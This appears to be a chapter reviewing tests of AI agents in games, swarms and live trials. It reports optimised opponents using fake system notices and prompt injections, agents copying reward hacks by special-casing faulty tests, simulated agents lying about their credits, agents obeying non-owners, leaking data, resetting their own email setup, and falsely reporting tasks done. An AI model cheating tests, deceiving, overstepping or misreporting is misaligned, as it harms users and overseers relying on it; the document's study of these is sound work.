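- In the project game, each agent decides how much to pay towards a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each. If the payments fall short, both agents get their money back.

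The search for a better opponent works as follows.

1. The opponent starts with plain instructions, which give the rules, its own costs or values, and the aim of maximising its payoff.
2. A program writes three variants of each set of instructions.
3. Each variant plays several games against the target, which stays the same throughout.
4. The program keeps the four variants with the highest average profit and returns to step 2, for five rounds in all.

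The program has no definition of an attack, and no judge reads the messages. The opponent ran on GPT-5.2 in every test. After the search, the original and the optimised opponent each played 20 new games against the target. The new games matter because the optimised opponent had probably been lucky in some of the games used to select it.

### Bargains worse than no deal

When the agents in the bargaining game agree, their joint surplus after costs is always 100 − 60 = 40, so an even split of the 100 points gives each a surplus of 20. If an opponent's surplus is more than 40, the target's is negative, although the target could have had zero by refusing. The table shows the average surplus per game for the six targets.

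| Target | Opponent, before search | Opponent, after search | Target, after search | Target with protective rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

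All six targets lost points on average. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 points in all 20 of its games. The opponent gained the least against GPT-5.2, but the two surpluses in that row add up to 26 instead of 40, which fits 13 deals in 20 games. In those 13 games, the opponent would have earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20, more than MiniMax-M2.5 lost per deal. GPT-5.2 came out ahead of MiniMax-M2.5 overall only because it sometimes walked away without a deal.

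The paper's 95% intervals are for the opponent's average after the search, although the paper describes them as intervals for the opponent's gain from the search. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 25.3 to 52.9, while the gain is 18.85. Subtracting the starting average gives a rough interval of 5 to 33 for the gain, so the gain is clearly above zero but its size is very uncertain. The intervals for the other five targets are much narrower.

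The opponent's average surplus rose in the other games too. In the trade game, it exceeded 40 against five of the six targets, so those targets rented out the chip below cost at least some of the time. GPT-OSS-120B charged about 20 for a rental that cost it 40. In the project game, it paid the full 100 every time for a project worth 70 to it, while the opponent paid nothing. In the auction, the opponent's surplus reached 29 out of a possible 30 against the same model, so the opponent usually won with a bid close to zero.

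The optimised opponents posed as officials, invented rules and penalties, and misdescribed the game's scoring. Wang and colleagues stress that these were mostly negotiation tactics rather than jailbreaks. Some of their message categories contain only hard bargaining, but several others consist of fake system notices telling the target to ignore its instructions, which are ordinary prompt injections.

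### Protective rules and the old opponent

To protect the targets, Wang and colleagues picked out the most damaging games and had each target model write a short list of rules based on its mistakes. They put this list at the top of the target's prompt. With the rules, all six targets had a positive average surplus in the bargaining game.

This is a big improvement on losing 25 points, but an agent that rejected every offer would also have avoided the losses. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 1.55, hardly better than such an agent. Before the search, the same targets had presumably earned 18 to 20 points per game. The averages do not show whether the protected agents reject most offers or accept barely profitable ones. If the rules just make an agent distrustful, it will also turn down honest partners, so a tester should have it play ordinary opponents again.

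The opponent in this test was also the old one, which had no chance to adapt to the rules. The paper has one sentence on newly optimised opponents, which calls the evidence preliminary and gives no figures. It reports that the protected targets do well in most settings, but that a minority need further rounds of attack and defence.

Research on the board game Go shows why agents should be tested against new opponents. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of KataGo, a program far stronger than human players, that had practised against a known attack. This version never lost to the original attacker. After the researchers trained the attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. The extra training used only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

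### Why efficiency misses exploitation

If a tester judged the bargaining games by realised efficiency, GPT-5.2 would come last, although it was the only target that often refused a bad deal. It refused about a third of the deals and would score only 26/40, or 65%. When GPT-OSS-120B accepts 5 points, it loses 25 and its opponent gains 65. The total is 40, the highest possible, so realised efficiency is 100%, the same as for an even split.

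The auction has the same problem, since the item is worth 30 to whichever bidder wins it.

Exploitability measures this harm. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it, for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as the gap between the result that the best strategy could guarantee and the agent's result against its worst possible opponent. In the bargaining game, an agent can guarantee itself zero points by refusing every unprofitable deal, so GPT-OSS-120B fell at least 25 points short. The shortfall could be larger against an opponent the search did not find.

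A tester can record how often an agent accepts a loss, what share of the surplus it gets and how often the two sides reach a deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured all three in 15,000 negotiations between five models. Where a deal could benefit both sides, each model accepted a loss in fewer than 1% of negotiations. Where no such deal existed, some sellers accepted a loss more often, up to 2.3% of the time for GPT-4.1. These rates are far lower than the bargaining losses above would suggest. But nobody had optimised the opposing models, and the prompt required every agent to calculate its gain before accepting.

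How agents divide the surplus matters even when none of them accepts a loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy from a seller that could not sell below its cost. In tests where a deal could benefit both sides, the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 without this training each reached one about 92% of the time. The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in its deals, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4, but an efficiency ratio would be about the same for both because it doesn't measure how the surplus is divided.

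### A liar in a coordination game

Some adversaries harm others without gaining from it. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, put a liar into a Stag Hunt, a game in which four agents each choose stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that chooses hare always gets 3, and one that chooses stag gets nothing if anyone else chooses hare. Before choosing, each agent sends the others a non-binding one-word message, which game theorists call cheap talk. The liar was a script that always announced stag and then chose hare. Each setting had 20 trials of five rounds.

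Without a liar, all four agents chose stag in 77% of rounds. With one liar the figure was 0%, but the rules guarantee this, so it is not evidence about the models. The three honest agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after they had seen the liar's choice, and 38% in the fifth. They averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by always choosing hare.

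Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched permanently to hare and earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama kept returning to stag and earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types of behaviour, but GPT-4o did not consistently fit either type. It switched permanently to hare in every trial with four players and in fewer than half of the trials with five or six.

The liar gained nothing from its lies, because choosing hare earns 3 points whatever the others do. It would have scored more by choosing stag with the rest, so a search that selects adversaries for their own score would not find this liar. A tester worried about sabotage has to reward the adversary for the others' losses instead.

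### Who can talk to whom

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could see whose messages, at first without a liar. In a ring, each agent sees only the messages of its two neighbours. In a star, the agent at the centre sees all messages and the others see only the centre's. The table shows how often all four agents chose stag.

| | Everyone sees all messages | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt explains who sees what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
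| Prompt does not mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents stop cooperating because they know that some messages are hidden from them, not because they lack the information. The prompts do not isolate this cause. The prompt that explained the limits on which messages agents could see also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players and the past choices of any player whose messages the agent could not see. A fairer test would use a prompt that states the limits without raising the question of safety.

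Without a liar, honest agents in the star chose stag 24% of the time. When the researchers added a liar, the rate was 28% if the liar was at the edge and 13% if it was at the centre, so only a liar at the centre made a detectable difference. With a liar and no limits on messages, honest agents chose stag 50% of the time. The researchers take the lower rates in the star as a sign that lies and restricted communication make each other worse, but the rate there was already low without a liar.

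Stag cannot succeed with a liar in the group, so lower cooperation also left the honest agents better off. They earned 2.6 points per round with the liar at the centre of the star, compared with 1.5 when everyone saw all messages. The honest agents' payoff is therefore a better measure of harm than the rate of cooperation when a liar is present.

### An adversary that controls the network

An adversary can also act through the environment. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained one against congestion controllers, the programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. A good controller uses most of the available bandwidth without letting data pile up in a queue. Two of the six controllers, Orca and Canopy, had learned their behaviour from data, and the other four followed rules written by engineers. The adversary changed the available bandwidth from moment to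 moment, as other users' traffic might. Its reward increased with the amount of bandwidth the controller left unused.

The researchers capped the average size of the adversary's bandwidth changes. Without a cap, it kept switching between 1 and 96 megabits per second, which would defeat any controller and so reveal nothing useful. They also penalised the adversary whenever queues were shorter than normal. A controller that sends less data usually has shorter queues, so without this penalty, low bandwidth use might reflect a reasonable trade-off for shorter queues. They compared the adversary with random bandwidth changes under the same cap.

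The researchers saved the most damaging sequence of bandwidth changes from each controller's own adversary and replayed it on all six controllers. The table shows the share of bandwidth used.

| Controller | Type | Random changes | Sequence from its own adversary | Worst of the six sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | learned | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Canopy | learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
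| Cubic | written rules | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% |
| TCP Illinois | written rules | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| TCP Vegas | written rules | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| TCP LP | written rules | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% |

For four of the six controllers, a sequence meant for another controller did more damage than the sequence from their own adversary, so their own adversaries had not found the worst case. A tester who used only TCP LP's own adversary would have reported a loss of 10 percentage points instead of 30.

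Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust, because these lost 7 and 12 points while the others lost 17 to 30. This conclusion depends on the sequences borrowed from other adversaries. Against their own adversaries, Cubic lost 8 points and Orca lost 10.

Training Orca on adversarial sequences raised its bandwidth use on an adversarial sequence from 85.5% to 91.7%. As with the protective rules in the bargaining game, the researchers report no result for a new adversary trained against the improved version. It is also unclear how much the retraining reduced bandwidth use under ordinary conditions. Under random changes, the retrained Orca's bandwidth use is 94.7% in one of the paper's tables and 90.8% in another, compared with 95.6% before retraining.

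### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no way to exploit an agent, the agent may be robust or the search may be poor. Timbers and colleagues tested their search method on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Their trained opponent won 1.61 units per game out of a possible 2.33, or 69%, against a player that always matches the other's bet. A search method designed for poker won 99% of the possible amount. Against a player that acts at random, the trained opponent won 99% and the poker method 65%. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it makes sense to try several methods and report the highest figure. The adversarial search in the prompt auction also gives only a lower bound.

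An attacker's training can also stall before it finds a weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that learned to beat an early version of a chess program but not later ones. They suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. Three versions of the defender seemed harder to beat than the others, but the last attacker beat those too, so the earlier attackers had probably stopped improving too soon.

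A capable opponent does not necessarily make a test hard, either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), attackers won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo by exploiting flaws in that program, but they played Go so badly that they lost to human amateurs. Similarly, the trained buyer with 30 billion parameters got better prices than much larger models. Readers can therefore tell little about how hard a test was from the name of the model that plays the opponent.

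The number of games also matters. If a target accepts no losses in 20 games against one opponent, its true rate of accepting losses from that opponent could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A different opponent might get it to accept losses more often.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single success rate of an attack with a curve that shows how success rises with the computing power spent. If attackers get ten attempts, a model that fails on the first and one that fails on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes much more computing power to attack. For economic games, the curve could show the target's average loss. If the curve is still rising at the end, a search with more computing power would probably find a larger loss. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the loss may have reached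 its maximum or the search may be stuck.

The search in *Profit is the Red Team* was fairly small, with about 50 to 60 sets of instructions per target. The losses it found are real, but a longer search might find larger ones. To let others judge the strength of such a test, a tester should report:

- what the adversary can see and do, and whether its reward is its own profit or the others' losses;
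- which model or program it runs on, and whether it has trained to exploit this target;
- how many variants it tried, how many games each played and how much computing power this took;
- how the same search performs against an agent with a known weakness;
- how a protected agent performs against a new opponent, optimised with at least the same budget as the first.

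## Swarm simulations

Researchers run swarm simulations to find patterns across a large population of agents. One is contagion, where agents misled by a liar spread its influence to others that never met it. In a group of four, the liar can mislead only the other three. Researchers also look for conventions, where everyone makes the same choice because the others do, and for herding, which already appeared in the small capacity games. They also look for coordination overhead, which grows as each agent has more others to ask and answer.

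The results of a swarm simulation depend heavily on the researcher's design choices, mainly which agents see one another's actions, how much each agent remembers, which models the agents run on and how long the simulation lasts.

### Agreement on a meaningless choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied how AI agents form conventions. Half of the agents start with one meaningless label, such as k, and half with another, such as z. A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it the current label of every other agent and asks which label it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and nothing rewards agreement. The run ends once each agent has had ten turns on average. With 50 agents, all 20 runs on GPT-4 Turbo ended in unanimous agreement, and none of the 20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

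One formula describes nearly all the models. Let m be the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second. An agent then chooses the first label with probability

½[1 + tanh(βm)]

β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents have the first label, so m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses that label with 60% probability, which matches the existing split. At β = 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, the probability is 82%, so the majority grows.

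A larger group needs a stronger force β to reach unanimity. Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is 3.45 for 1,000 agents. For most models, β falls as the list of other agents gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues therefore estimated that the largest group that can still agree has about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

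A group above its limit can still herd. At β = 2.5, a group of 1,000 would count as uncoordinated even though about 993 of its agents would settle on the same choice.

The study became known through news stories such as *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). The evidence for agreement among 1,000 agents is thin. In the preprint, the average time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers inferred from the model's majority force that 1,000 agents could agree.

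### Starting point, memory and group size

In a later study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave the two options a meaning by using 100 pairs of opposing opinions, with nine models. They added a term to the formula to represent the model's own preference, which can work against the majority's influence.

In simulations with 50 agents on Gemma 3 27B, each agent held one of two views on how to classify gender. Runs that started from an even split always ended with the same view. When 70% of the agents started with the other view, nearly all of them converged on one view in some runs and on the other in the rest. When 90% started with it, almost all runs kept the initial majority view. The researchers use the term "collective misalignment" to mean only that the group ended up with the opposite of the view it would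 have chosen from an even start.

Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect on such a group. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents that never changed their view, and the 50 ordinary agents kept their new view after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. But even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect when the topic was renewable energy.

Every agent in both studies saw the whole group and remembered nothing. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) instead had agents meet in random pairs. Each agent chose one of two words, scored points if its partner chose the same one, and remembered its last few meetings. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

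In these simulations, larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in 100% at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For another pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

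Larger groups had more trouble agreeing in the earlier convention study, but in this one their outcome was more certain. This is likely because an agent that sees everyone must read a longer list as the group grows, while an agent that remembers only a few meetings has the same task whatever the group's size.

### A cheat in the shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads from one AI agent to another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, writing down the design and analysis before each one. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, 16,129 of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

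Each agent receives a programming problem in which one of the visible tests is wrong. For example, the test might expect 7 for an input whose correct output is 8. An honest agent submits correct code that fails the test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent breaks its instructions by adding a line that returns 7 for that input.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program had labelled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

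In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

### Contagion or similarity

The gap between 94% and 4% could arise without contagion, because teammates run on the same model and work on the same problem. If cheating is easy, several will probably cheat independently, and those who do so in later rounds will have had a cheat in their record. If cheating is hard, nobody cheats, so nobody sees a cheat. Agents may also seek out bad examples. According to Anderson, agents in a real swarm incident were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already exploring how to cheat.

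To rule this out, the experimenter has to decide which agents see a cheat. Vaid planted a cheater's code in some agents' records but not others', using the same model and problems for both groups. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in how prone they are to cheat, so a large difference in their behaviour must come from the record. The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
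|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a cheat therefore does cause cheating, but for GPT-5.6-luna one accepted cheat raises the cheating rate by 52 percentage points, much less than the 90 points in the team experiment. Models also differ in how they respond. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

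### Labels and warnings

An accepted cheat gives an agent a method that works and a sign that the system allows it. Vaid separated these two effects by changing only the label on the record. When the acceptance was marked as reversed by an audit, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. Apparent permission therefore increased cheating, but most agents still cheated without it.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheating code still cheated. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

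Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm without this safeguard. Its platform automatically added every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones, to a shared library.

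The habit of cheating also carried over to new problems, though mainly within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70% of cases, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the other 191 were live. On the first of two problems, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, and was still rising when the runs ended. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

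In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid had chosen only the position of the first cheater, so similarity between neighbours is again a possible explanation. Comparing the planted cheater's neighbours with agents elsewhere in the first round would avoid this problem. The 44% also includes agents whose neighbours had started cheating by themselves. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these early cheaters must have started on their own. A separate experiment may explain why, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and none did with an empty record.

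### Twice as many agents to answer

Contagion and conventions arise because agents influence one another's choices. Coordination can fail even when every agent has the same goal and can help the others without penalty. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents 100 pieces of information to share over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. Agents could request pieces from one another and send copies without penalty, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. When agents followed a simple program that requested everything they needed and answered every request, ten completed about 200 tasks and twenty completed about 400.

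Yadav and colleagues report that doubling the group from ten to twenty agents cut "pipeline efficiency" from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, but the two figures in each pair measure different things. The ten-agent figure is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the pieces, while the twenty-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400. Elsewhere in the paper, they also calculate the ten-agent figure the second way, which allows a fair comparison.

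| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of 200 | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 17.2% | 18.4% |

Gemini therefore lost about 7 points when the group doubled from ten agents to twenty, and o3-mini lost about 5. DeepSeek-R1 lost much more, with twenty agents completing no more tasks than ten had, although its results varied widely between runs.

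The number of requests may explain part of the shortfall. When the researchers automatically sent every agent's requests to all holders of the missing pieces, o3-mini's output in groups of ten fell from 50% to 17% of the program's. They attribute the drop to agents withholding information. But o3-mini had answered 95% of requests before the change, so the agents may have had too many requests to handle.

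### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Some effects depend more on how long a simulation runs than on how many agents it has. Emergence AI simulated five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could move around, trade, vote on rules, write blogs and attack one another, and they died if their energy ran out. Each of four towns used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The table combines the crimes and survivors in *Emergence World*, the company's own report, with the deceptions its researchers confirmed from the logs.

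| Town | Punches, thefts and arson | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Grok's town died out after about four days, so its crime rate was about 46 crimes a day, the same as Gemini's. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within a week. Claude's town had no crime but the most confirmed deception. Typically, an agent said it had no credits left and begged for one when it still had some in its account.

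The town's rules encouraged some of the violence. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same study, includes the prompt given to the agents. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore "influence", one of an agent's four needs, although it also states that violence is criminal.

Emergence AI concludes from the mixed town that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others. The two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the all-Claude town. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. But two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents in the mixed town, and the third committed three. The three agents had different roles and relationships, and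 the effects of those differences cannot be separated from chance in a single run. The total of 237 differs from the 352 in the company's report.

### The run as the unit of evidence

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times", but does not say how many, and took its figures from one representative run per town. It reports that the exact numbers varied between runs but the general behaviour did not. Akkil and colleagues say that they make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and that they used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. Angelo's (2026) press article on the study nevertheless had a headline that called Claude the safest.

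One run can show that an outcome is possible in a given environment, but it is little evidence of how often the outcome occurs. If a town has no crime in one run, the true share of runs with crime could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. After five runs without crime, the upper limit would be 45%.

The thousands of actions within a run are not independent observations, because they all belong to one chain of events. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting them as if they were. If a researcher simulates a wireless network once and records a million data packets, the experiment has one unit observed a million times. Researchers can avoid this error by summarising each run in one number and comparing those numbers across runs.

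Correlation between agents limits the evidence in a run just as it limits how far a group's errors average out. If the average correlation between two agents' outcomes is ρ, then N agents in one run provide as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. At ρ = 0.1, the 191 live agents in one of Vaid's networks are worth about ten. In the gender example, where almost all 50 agents end up with the same view and either view can win, ρ is close to 1 and the whole group counts as about one observation.

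| Study | Agents per run | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, meaningless labels, GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 20 |
| The same, largest group | 1,000 | 1 |
| De Marzo and colleagues, opposing opinions | 50 | 25 |
| Flint and colleagues, recorded probabilities | 24 | 1,000 |
| Vaid, networks on the first problem | 256 | 4 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 | 5 |
| Emergence AI | 10 | "several", one reported |

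Vaid counted each live agent once per round, so the networks supply 9,167 of the study's 20,111 agents. These counts imply that, on the first problem, four networks had silent honest agents and four had warnings. If all four networks with warnings had less cheating than all four without, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 70, which would be fairly good evidence that warnings work.

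Vaid also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, with randomly linked networks. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones. The comparison apparently had two networks of each kind, so even if both clustered networks had less cheating than both random ones, that would happen by chance one time in six. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

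To count as independent, repeated runs also need different seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge among agents, does not treat runs with the same seed as independent because they share populations and networks. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 simulations of an online forum with identical settings but different seeds, which let the researchers calculate a margin of error for every result.

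Rerunning a task with new seeds shows how much results vary on that task, but not whether they hold on another. Vaid's planted-record experiments mostly used 14 problems per condition, while the networks used two. None of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem cheated, which running more networks on the first would not have revealed.

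## What carries over to deployed systems

The agents in a swarm simulation don't act on anyone's behalf, so the outcome doesn't affect anyone. Researchers have come closer to real use in trials where agents trade people's belongings or have working email accounts and tools. These trials are small, but they expose problems that simulations leave out and help an operator judge which simulated results to rely on.

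### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and traded on the company's Slack without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, which the employees then exchanged in person.

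Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same employees and goods, but only one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees learned which market was real only after they answered a survey about all four.

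People with the stronger model, Opus, got better terms than people with Haiku. An Opus agent sold one employee's broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Using items that sold in more than one market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect is 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also made about two more deals than Haiku users, and the average agent made between five and six. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were simply better at finding good opportunities.

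The price advantage comes at the expense of the other party to the deal. If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by about 23 cents. Each employee can therefore gain by getting a better agent, but upgrading everyone's agent would hardly change prices.

The survey found no sign that people noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. But 28 people are too few to rule out that many noticed. If 70% of all such users preferred their Opus result, a survey of this size would fail to detect that preference about half the time.

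### Books in six offices

The Project Deal agents knew only what their owners had said in interviews, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much such gaps in knowledge matter. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could compare their rankings with the agents'.

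When ranking ten books, the agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their owners did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they did not know enough about their owners.

Simulated markets usually leave this loss out. Magentic Marketplace gives the assistant the customer's exact order and calculates welfare from that same order. If Project Swap had scored trades by the agents' own rankings, an agent that traded perfectly on a wrong ranking would have shown no loss.

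Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Such re-runs are useful because they keep the real people's conversations, goods and preferences and repeat only the trading. A real market happens once, so nobody can tell how much of its result was luck, for example which agents happened to meet first. A fully simulated market can run many times, but its customers are invented.

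1. The tester repeats the market with the original models and instructions. The spread of results shows how much chance matters. If the real result lies far outside this spread, the simulation is missing something.
2. The tester changes one feature, such as the model, and repeats the market equally often.
3. The tester scores all the results by the people's own rankings.

The method suits Project Swap because only agents trade in it. If people had haggled alongside them, the tester would have needed a model of those people too. But a re-run keeps everyone's preferences and briefings fixed, so it cannot show what happens once people have seen a bad trade and brief their agents more carefully.

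The participants in both trials worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents. After an earlier trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, Anthropic said that its staff are not typical customers.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

Participants in Project Deal had little reason to attack each other's agents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a live test that included attacks. In February 2026 the team set up six agents, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, email account and lasting memory, and could use a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

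They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email about the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure and two confirmations, it reset its email setup and lost access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported a task as finished when the state of the system contradicted the report.

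Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they happen. They chose when and how to attack, so ten breaches in two weeks is not an estimate of the rate under ordinary use. They also let several people use one agent, against the safety advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents. An operator who follows this advice may be safe from some of the failures and should check which ones depend on shared access.

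We can also learn less from the trial about how agents act on one another than its length suggests, because most actions began with a message from a person and the agents rarely used the functions that would have let them act on a schedule. But agents can start to interact when nobody has planned it. OpenAI reported that in 2026, agents in its internal evaluations began to communicate and cooperate although they were not meant to interact, in an incident that reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers should therefore check the logs for contact between agents even in tests meant to keep them apart.

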